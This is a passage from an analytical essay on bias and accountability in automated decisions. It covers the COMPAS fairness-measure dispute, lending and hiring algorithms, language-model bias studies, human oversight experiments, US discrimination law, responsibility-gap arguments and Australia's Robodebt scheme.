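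Lim, writing on Australian administrative law, expects courts to have difficulty applying the rule against bias to automated decision-makers. She recommends challenging defective decisions on other grounds, such as irrelevant considerations. The subjective test in *Morice* concerns a judge's personal conviction, which software does not have. The objective test seems more promising, because a court could ask what guarantees an agency has against bias in its data and cut-offs. But Sales warns that an opaque system may have to make a substantial number of decisions before anyone can see a pattern.

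Defenders of automation can reply that human judges are a poor standard. Someone whose chance of asylum is 5 or 88 per cent, depending on which judge a clerk randomly assigns, might well prefer a single rule for everybody. This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks human decisions are already impartial, but it supports only the claim that software treats like cases alike. It does not show that the rule is free of its makers' interests or of prejudice in the records. A single rule could also spread the stricter Miami judge's approach to every courtroom, whereas having many judges lets at least some applicants escape any one judge's mistake.

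### Why fairness measures conflict

The best-known dispute about how to measure bias in software concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that similar shares of the black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend, so the label meant about the same thing for both groups.

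Chouldechova showed that both findings could be correct, and that one largely followed from the other. Northpointe's measure is called predictive parity. ProPublica's is part of error rate balance, which requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In any group, the quantities obey this identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
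- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk.

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of 1,000, the score correctly labels 1,000 × p × (1−FNR) reoffenders high-risk. For each of them, it also labels an average of (1−PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders high-risk. Dividing those false positives by all 1,000 × (1−p) non-reoffenders gives the FPR. The table shows two invented groups, each with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3.

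| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 233 | 140 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 47% (233 of 500) | 20% (140 of 700) |

If two groups have different base rates but equal positive predictive values (PPVs), they cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, unless the score never flags a non-reoffender or never flags a reoffender. Better prediction narrows the gap in false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.9, the rates would be about 8 and 3 per cent.

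A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. To bring group A's rate down to 20 per cent while keeping the PPV at 60 per cent, the score would have to miss 70 per cent of group A's reoffenders instead of 30. Alternatively, the court could use a higher cut-off for group A and let the PPVs differ. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may be preferable in some cases. But with separate cut-offs, two people with the same score could get different labels because of their group, which looks like a plain breach of the principle of treating like cases alike. Supporters of separate cut-offs could answer that the two people are not alike if the police record one group's offences more thoroughly.

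For impartiality, the identity shows only that a gap in false positive rates does not prove favouritism, because a score without favouritism can produce the same gap. It applies equally to human judges who label people high-risk, so replacing the software with a person would not remove the conflict.

The identity does not clear COMPAS of bias either. In Chouldechova's data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, these would make the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one, but ProPublica found a ratio of nearly two. The rest of the gap reflects other differences, mainly that the score missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. The reoffending rates also come from police and court records, so if the police catch one group more often, the identity does not correct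 for that distortion.

Equal positive predictive values (PPVs) are also compatible with prejudice. A lender could assess white applicants on their full financial history and black applicants only by neighbourhood, then set the cut-offs so that a "high-risk" label was equally reliable for both groups. The lender would satisfy predictive parity even though it had refused to assess black applicants as individuals.

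Comparing similar people is more informative. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that a black defendant's odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times a white defendant's. After she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. This gap needs explaining but does not prove partiality, because COMPAS uses other information and reoffending rates may still differ among people who match on those facts. Studies of other tools often do not report enough to make the comparison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies that found pretrial tools about equally valid across racial groups. The review relied on predictive parity, however, and they warn that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

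Which measure matters most depends on what happens to people with a high score. If they go to jail, a false positive jails someone who would have done no harm, so a group with a high false positive rate has a strong complaint. If they get a place on a drug treatment programme instead, the people with the strongest complaint may be those wrongly labelled low-risk.

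## Lending and hiring: whether bias comes from the model or the reviewer

Before a bank or an employer can correct a bias in its decisions, it has to find out where the bias comes from. Taking away loan officers' discretion should help if they treat some applicants worse than others, but if the model learned from distorted records, it removes the people who might have noticed the problem. Lending and hiring offer unusually good evidence on the source of bias, because lenders automated at different times and because experimenters can show people a model with a known bias.

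### What the software knows and what the officer knows

HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a German research institute's summary of interviews, describes how German banks divide lending decisions between software and staff. A credit bureau usually supplies a score, which the bank feeds into a "traffic light" system that calculates the risk of default. Green means approval and red means refusal. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and decides. Front-desk staff meet the customer and can see the score, but they have no authority over clear cases. Most of these systems still apply fixed if-then rules rather than learning from data.

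The software works from income, existing debts and repayment history. Staff may also know why a number looks bad. One adviser told HIIG that he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually. Parental leave lowers the income figure the software uses, but a caseworker knows that the drop is probably temporary.

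This knowledge helps only if the light turns yellow or someone at the front desk speaks up. The gardener's estimated risk of 11 per cent would produce a red light at her bank, so no analyst would see that she pays her rent on time. If the bank raised the upper limit for yellow to 15 per cent, an analyst could take her rent payments into account. But analysts would then decide more cases, and any prejudices they have would affect more people.

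### Lenders that took discretion away

The best case for removing discretion comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, under which private lenders made loans to small American firms during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans, so lenders had little reason to worry about default. In an earlier version of *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than comparable firms to get their loan from a fintech lender (a largely automated online company) rather than a traditional bank. The gap was larger in places with more racial hostility.

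When traditional banks automated their own processing, their lending to Black-owned firms also went up, which suggests that the pattern doesn't only reflect Black owners preferring to apply online. Howell and colleagues think that automation removed some human bias, made small loans worth processing and let banks serve more distant customers. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan found many more signs of fraud in fintech loans (*Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, 2023), though Howell and colleagues argue that fraud cannot fully explain their results.

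The pandemic programme was unusual because lenders were checking forms against eligibility rules rather than predicting who would repay. The study therefore shows what happens when software replaces a clerk's discretion, but provides little evidence about models that estimate risk.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Robert Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) examines mortgages that lenders sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take over the risk of default. The companies charge for that risk according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Lenders pay the same charge for two borrowers in the same cell, so a difference in the borrowers' interest rates cannot reflect creditworthiness.

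In a 2019 version of the study, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $237 a year. Fintech lenders' gaps were about 40 per cent smaller than those of face-to-face lenders. In the published version, however, fintech lenders' gaps were no smaller than other lenders' on loans sold to the two companies, and were smaller only on some government-insured mortgages.

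A pricing algorithm can charge one racial group more than another without knowing anyone's race. If it charges more to people who seem unlikely to compare offers, a group with fewer lenders nearby will pay more.

Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo dispute how much of the gap is due to discrimination. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), they studied government-insured loans and also counted discount points, which are upfront fees a borrower can pay for a lower rate. Differences in points offset the racial gaps in interest rates. Comparing only the rates could therefore make borrowers who paid less in points seem to have been charged more overall.

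To study refusals, Bhutta, Hizmo and Daniel Ringo used data on both the recommendation of race-blind underwriting software and the lender's decision for each application (*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, 2025). The software recommended approval less often for minority applicants, mainly because they had lower credit scores and more debt relative to the value of their homes. After the researchers accounted for observable risk factors, a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points in refusals remained, and unobserved risks explained at least part of it. Loan officers' bias therefore seems to account for only a small share of the gap in refusals. Most of the gap comes from differences in wealth and credit history, which both the software and the officers consider.

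*Rise of the Machines*, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, studies a car lender that, unlike the lenders above, randomly assigned borrowers to an algorithm or a human underwriter. Loans underwritten by the algorithm earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a default rate 6.8 per cent lower. The algorithm's advantage was greater for complex loans, which many people would expect a human to handle better. Because the experiment mainly measured profit and default, it is strong evidence that the algorithm predicts well but leaves open whether it treats groups alike.

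### When the file itself is thin

A model can also disadvantage people because it has little data about them. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers. The main reason was that these borrowers more often have thin files, meaning few past loans and accounts, which give any model less information to predict from.

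To see why noise matters, suppose a lender combines what an applicant's file suggests with the average risk among all applicants:

estimate = average + r × (file − average)

Here r is the reliability of the file, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). Suppose the average risk is 12 per cent and two applicants' files both indicate a risk of 6 per cent. If the first applicant has a full file, with r = 0.8, the estimate is 7.2 per cent. If the second has a thin file, with r = 0.3, it is 10.2 per cent. A bank with a cut-off of 10 per cent would lend to the first applicant and refuse the second, although both files indicate the same risk. The refusal also keeps the second file thin, because someone who gets no loan cannot build a repayment record.

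The bank has not been hostile to anyone, and the formula handles uncertainty sensibly. Changing the model would not help much, since Blattner and Nelson found that poor model fit explained little of the problem. They estimate that making scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the disparities in approval rates. Lenders would need more information about people with little credit history, such as their rent payments, to do this. A loan officer can ask each applicant for it, or the bank could add rent to the data for everybody.

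### Language models as underwriters and recruiters

A language model draws on associations from its training text as well as the data in an applicant's file. Donald Bowen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked models from several companies whether to approve the loan and at what rate. The models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often, and charging them higher rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. With the main model, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to be unbiased closed the approval gap.

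That remedy can fail. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), had models screen job applicants using prompts with details that an employer would normally supply, such as the company's name, its culture and a demand to select only the best. Despite anti-bias instructions, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent. The racial bias ran in the opposite direction to that in the mortgage study. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. An employer or bank therefore cannot assume it knows which way a new model is biased, and has to test the model with the prompt it will actually use.

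### The Joint Research Centre experiment

If a model is biased, a reviewer may correct the bias, pass it on or add one of her own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment to find out what reviewers do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment in three steps.

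First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. To simulate a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. On average, they solved 61 sums and returned 108 points.

Next, the researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model for each task used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" one left out gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

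In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to see the fair model's grades and 477 to see the generic model's. The interface showed a grade for each characteristic as well as for the applicant overall, so people using the generic model might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female". The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. To give the professionals a reason to follow good advice, the researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

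Most participants did not follow the model. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. The table shows what they lost as a result, with figures from the longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

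| | Applicants they chose | Applicants the model recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no model (points returned) | 109.1 | – |
| Lending, fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, no model (sums solved) | 59.1 | – |
| Hiring, fair model | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Hiring, generic model | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Professionals did no better than random choice when they decided alone, and having a model did not help them. The generic models discriminated, yet their recommendations were the most profitable in this experiment. However, the researchers had no separate data to test the models on, so they may have overstated how much following the recommendations would have earned.

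Although the professionals mostly ignored the advice, their choices still moved towards it. Without a model, they tended to favour women and Germans, even though 51 per cent had said beforehand that they preferred men. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women. According to the conference paper, they discriminated against women with the generic model, but the longer report finds a clear reversal only among male professionals.

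The result on nationality is easier to interpret. The generic model made people less likely to choose Italians, and the change was greatest among Italian professionals. They had shown no such bias on their own, so it came from the model. German professionals already had their own bias against Italians, and the fair model, which ignored nationality, did not change it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested the worry that a prejudiced reviewer could use a fair model's accurate grades as a baseline and then adjust them to suit her preferences more precisely. They found no sign of this. People's stated preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model.

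### How advice that people mostly ignore can still change the result

When there are only two applicants, someone who ignores the model will agree with it about half the time. An agreement rate of 55 per cent therefore means the advice had little influence on most choices, although even a small influence matters if it is always in the same direction.

Suppose professionals choose between a man and a woman 100 times, and without the model they would pick the woman 53 times. The model recommends the man in 80 of the pairs. The professionals do what it recommends in 15 pairs and ignore it in the other 85. They now pick the woman about 48 times, so a slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men. Yet they agree with the model in only about 56 pairs.

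If another model recommended men and women equally often, the same professionals would agree with it in about 57 or 58 pairs and still pick the woman about 53 times. The two agreement rates are almost identical, so an employer that monitored only override rates would not see that only the discriminatory model changes who gets the job.

The grades for each characteristic may have influenced recruiters separately from the overall recommendation. A recruiter can reject the recommendation and still remember the minuses beside "Italian". Gaudeul and colleagues found that the grades for nationality pushed choices towards Germans, while those for gender had only a marginal effect. They had included the grades to make the model transparent, but this may have given its bias another way to influence recruiters.

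In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, people said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. That seems sensible, since few people could notice a shift of five choices in a hundred by themselves.

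### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Human reviewers did better at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. Since 2023 they have first seen a recommendation algorithm's list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. They divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

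The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and searched for themselves, and 0.854 when they looked at the list first and then searched. In the second case, the candidates recruiters selected from the list had a ratio of 0.791, and those they found afterwards had a ratio of 0.876. If Jobindex had contacted the algorithm's top candidates directly, the ratio would have been 0.699.

The recruiters reduced the algorithm's bias without removing it. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm learned from years when recruiters could see names and photographs. They also think that closer attention made selection fairer, because the ratio was higher for candidates recruiters clicked on than for those they only saw, and highest for those they contacted.

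The claim that people and software together were fairest is weaker. Recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed or which industry it was in. For the jobs where they used it, the algorithm's top candidates were slightly more balanced (0.710) than for all jobs (0.699), which suggests that those jobs were different to begin with. The advantage over manual searching is also only 0.041. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers give it as 0.063 at one point, but that figure covers only the later searches.

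It is also unclear how the recruiters corrected the bias. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from them, so they could not have deliberately picked more women. Perhaps the algorithm gave too much weight to details that are more common in men's CVs, and the recruiters judged those details irrelevant. The overall ratio also compares women with everyone in the database rather than with people qualified for the job. The ratio varied widely between fields. It was 0.73 in childcare, where 64 per cent of the CVs are women's, and 1.39 for executive posts, where 75 per cent are men's.

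### Why some people followed biased advice so closely

An American experiment found far more compliance than the European one. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, choosing three of five candidates each time. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic ones were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. When people saw no recommendations or balanced ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates.

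When the simulated AI recommended only one racial group, whether white or non-white, people favoured that group up to 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers used milder biases that they had measured in real language models, people's choices closely matched the AI's rates. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant changed their choices in some conditions. Wilson and colleagues discarded about a third of the trials, some because people had chosen the unsuitable candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations, but the effect is much too large for these exclusions to explain.

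The two experiments differed in several ways that could affect compliance.

| | Joint Research Centre | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | HR and banking professionals | Online participants |
| Candidates | Differed in age, income, education and other ways | Four about equally qualified |
| Warning about the model | Told that the generic model could lead them to discriminate | Not told of the bias |
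| Pay | Depended on the applicant they chose | Fixed |
| Measure | Which of two applicants they chose | Which racial group supplied most of three choices |

The similarity of the candidates probably matters most. If four people could all do the job, following a recommendation is a convenient way to choose among them and has no downside. The professionals in the European experiment had their own reasons to disagree, and the researchers had just asked them to state which kinds of applicant they preferred. The American participants also had only four minutes to read five résumés.

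Some of the contrast comes from how Wilson and colleagues measured compliance. People had to pick three of four qualified candidates, so they could not choose equal numbers from each group. If the AI recommended both white candidates, a person who accepted them and then picked anyone else counted as favouring white candidates. The 90 per cent is therefore how often one group had the majority, and people could reach that figure by giving that group just one more place than the other.

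Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Real recruiters often face many similar applicants with little time, as in the American experiment, but they also have experience and some stake in the result. An employer that expects its recruiters to catch a biased model should worry most about shortlists of equally good candidates. Each choice from such a shortlist looks reasonable, so the recruiter has no evidence that the recommendation is wrong, and the bias shows only across many decisions.

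### What American law requires

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender that used the Joint Research Centre's generic model would be doing this, because gender is one of its inputs. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more, when the rule lacks adequate justification or a less harmful one would have served the lender's purpose as well. This is the more useful claim against software that doesn't use race as an input, particularly if the lender could have chosen an equally accurate model with smaller gaps between groups.

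The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give this enforcement the lowest priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also moved to close complaints that relied on it.

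But an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge let job applicants over 40 jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software had a disparate impact on them. Two months later the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state had alleged, among other things, that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the default rates of applicants' colleges. A lender's legal risk now depends heavily on the state it lends in and on whether the people it refuses can find out enough to sue.

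Lenders have a separate duty to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or a low score is not enough. If a scoring system produced the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. The CFPB said in 2022 that lenders must meet this duty however complex their algorithms are.

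The official commentary on Regulation B also covers cases like the German yellow light. If a score falls into a "gray band" and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons given must come from both the score and the person's assessment. An American gardener refused this way should learn which factors counted against her in the score and which in the analyst's assessment. But the analyst may not know how much the model influenced that assessment. In the European experiment, how much professionals said they had relied on the model was not significantly related to how often they followed it.

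## Accountability: who must answer for an automated decision

A letter can give the gardener correct reasons for refusing her loan without anyone being obliged to defend them. Accountability requires that someone else can ask whether the reasons were good enough. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face good or bad consequences as a result.

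Suppose the gardener complains to the bank and gets a standard letter back. The bank has given her information, but she cannot question the bank, and it faces no consequences. If she goes to an ombudsman who can demand the file, ask why the bank ignored nine years of rent and recommend a remedy, the bank is accountable for her case. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, which is why Bovens writes of "consequences" rather than sanctions. The consequences can also come from a body other than the one that investigated, as when an auditor exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

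A public agency usually answers to several forums that judge it by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court asks whether the agency's decisions were lawful, an auditor asks what they cost, and parliament asks whether the policy was good.

Professional bodies are forums too, and automation can move decisions away from the people who answer to them. A doctor who signs insurance denials without reading them risks a complaint to a medical board. Albiston and colleagues point out that medicine and many fields of engineering certify practitioners against professional standards, but software does not. The programmers who wrote the rule behind the denials therefore answer to no comparable board.

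### Blame, liability and transparency

Accountability differs from blame, although people often use "accountable" to mean "to blame". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, defines a morally responsible person as a rightful candidate for praise or blame. A minister who could not have prevented a clerk's mistake can still owe parliament an explanation for it, which makes him accountable without deserving blame. A careless programmer may deserve blame even if no forum has the power to question her.

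Legal liability is also different from accountability. A company can discharge its liability by paying a claim, without admitting anything or explaining its conduct.

Transparency gives a forum information it can use, but publishing a file doesn't oblige anyone to read it or act on it. Software is explainable if people can trace its outputs to its inputs. A six-item scorecard that the gardener could add up on paper would be perfectly explainable, but if she had nowhere to take a complaint, the bank still wouldn't have to answer to her for the weights.

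Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation, because giving an account comes after the event. An agency that asks welfare recipients to comment on a planned system lets them influence it, but has not yet answered for anything the system does.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers believe that learning software can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

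1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control over what produced it.
2. A learning system changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can foresee or control its particular outputs.
3. Therefore, when one of those outputs does harm, nobody is responsible for it.

The condition about foresight and control comes from ordinary practice. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's account, the maker transfers control to the user through an operating manual that describes how the machine will behave.

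Matthias illustrates the loss of control with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes to improve. Its maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible, but not that a particular passenger will get a lift on a particular morning. Matthias thinks that with a conventional program, by contrast, the programmer is rightly responsible for any misbehaviour, because someone wrote every line and can find and correct the faulty one.

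Many credit models are more predictable than the lift because they stop learning before a bank uses them. The bank could test its model in advance on 10,000 invented applications and look for absurd refusals. This test wouldn't cover every applicant, but a bank that skips it has chosen not to foresee problems that it could have foreseen.

### The choice to deploy

The Cambridge chapter argues against the claim that responsibility requires control. For example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy might have a seizure at the wheel and injure a cyclist. He could not control the car or predict when the seizure would happen, yet few people would excuse him, because he knew the risk and chose to drive. Similarly, someone who uses a learning system is responsible for the kinds of harm he foresaw or should have foreseen.

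Suppose a welfare office finds in tests that its software wrongly refuses 2 per cent of eligible claimants, and then uses it on 50,000 of them. Anyone can foresee that it will wrongly refuse about 1,000, though not which ones. Matthias replies that such a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. It may not show that anyone is to blame for a particular refusal, but a forum can still ask the head of the office why she considered 1,000 wrongful refusals acceptable and how she planned to find them.

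In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". It is often the main point for a claimant, because she objects to the office using such a system on her at all.

Someone who chooses to deploy an automated system is not fully to blame for every error it makes. The chapter accepts that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. It also suggests that most people would hold a soldier less responsible for killing the wrong man if he had relied on a drone's faulty search than if he had used a pistol.

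An agency can be accountable for an automated decision even when no one can fairly be blamed for it. Matthias starts from the conditions under which blame is fair, but a tribunal can order an agency to reverse a refusal and pay arrears without deciding that anyone deserves blame.

According to the chapter, a gap would not necessarily be a moral problem anyway. A programmer can stop an error from recurring, and a community can honour a victim, for example with a funeral, without punishing anyone. But the programmer will fix the error only if someone finds it and has a reason to admit it.

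### Many hands and the nearest ones

Often several people share responsibility for an automated decision and outsiders cannot tell how much belongs to each, which is known as the problem of many hands. An automated welfare decision might depend on a tax office that supplied the data, a contractor who wrote the software, a lawyer who approved it, a minister who set a savings target and a clerk who sent the letter. Some of them may have changed jobs by the time anyone notices a mistake.

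Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign accountability when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids having to work out who did what. It can make the person at the top answer for everyone, as parliaments do with ministers. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, although this is hard to justify outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each official by her own contribution, which Bovens considers morally the most adequate approach, though it also requires the most investigation.

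When an automated system fails, the blame may fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, because taking the blame protects the system's reputation in the way that part of a car crumples to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them. A filter had also been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

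The operators did make mistakes, so the complaint is that they received too large a share of the blame. The same is true of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that she had been distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

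An office can easily put its reviewers in the same position. In the earlier example, reviewers with 43 seconds per draft missed 350 errors a day. Each of those decisions has a reviewer's name on it, although the manager who sent 10,000 drafts to 20 people had far more control over the number of errors. Laws that require human involvement can make this worse unless they also give the people involved time and authority. A similar question of responsibility arises when detectives rely on a false face match.

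### Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, began as a pilot in July 2015 and ran until November 2019. It was far simpler than anything Matthias had in mind. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year. When the two did not match and the recipient could not explain why, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

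Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports that she earns nothing. Averaging divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income.

Suppose, with invented rates, that her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150.

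| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$975 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it while claiming for the same 13 fortnights would really owe A$5,525. His annual income is also A$26,000, so the two of them cannot be told apart by annual income. In a real case reported by The Conversation, a student worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. The system spread the wages over the whole year, including the months on a student benefit.

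Such errors were easy to foresee. About 53 per cent of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods, according to official statistics quoted by The Conversation. A lawyer interviewed by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explains that the agency had to be satisfied that someone was overpaid in a given fortnight, which an annual average cannot show. Instead, recipients in effect had to prove that they owed nothing. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, so some people needed payslips that were years old.

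The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, as Broker Daily reports, or roughly A$4,000 each. It also charged some of them penalties, on the legal basis that they had failed to report income. Officials seem to have treated an averaged debt as proof of that failure, which the later inquiry called "an extraordinary assumption" in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. The person in Elish's crumple zone is normally a worker beside the machine, but this scheme put the blame on the recipients, who were the nearest humans.

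### Why nobody had to answer for Robodebt sooner

Robodebt should have left no responsibility gap under Matthias's account, because people wrote its rule, anyone could check the calculation by hand, and the rule did not change while the scheme ran. The scheme still continued for more than four years.

Forums existed, but their judgements had little effect. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to a level where the ruling would have become public. It accepted the rulings in those cases and kept using averaging in others. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal could question and judge the department, but the consequences were limited to individual cases. The government abandoned the method in November 2019, when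 it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then reconstructed who had done what. The former judge Catherine Holmes, who led it, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023). Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging on this scale would need new legislation, but the proposal that reached the cabinet said it would not. The New Daily (2023) reports that Holmes found Scott Morrison, who had been the minister for social services and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison denies this.

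The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses, received over 958,000 documents from the government and, according to APRA, had a budget of about A$30 million. Publishing the software would have saved very little of this work, because the difficult questions were which officials knew that averaging was unlawful and whom they had told.

The commission could recommend consequences but not impose them. A sealed chapter named people for possible civil or criminal proceedings, and Holmes referred parts of the report to four bodies, including the federal police, a law society and the Public Service Commission. In 2024, the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, including two who had headed the department that ran the scheme. It could not penalise those who had already left.

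The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed that decision after a watchdog criticised how it had been made. It took evidence from more than 40 witnesses, including all six. Its task was to examine particular events, not the whole scheme, so even complete findings about these six people would not establish who should answer for the rest of the scheme.

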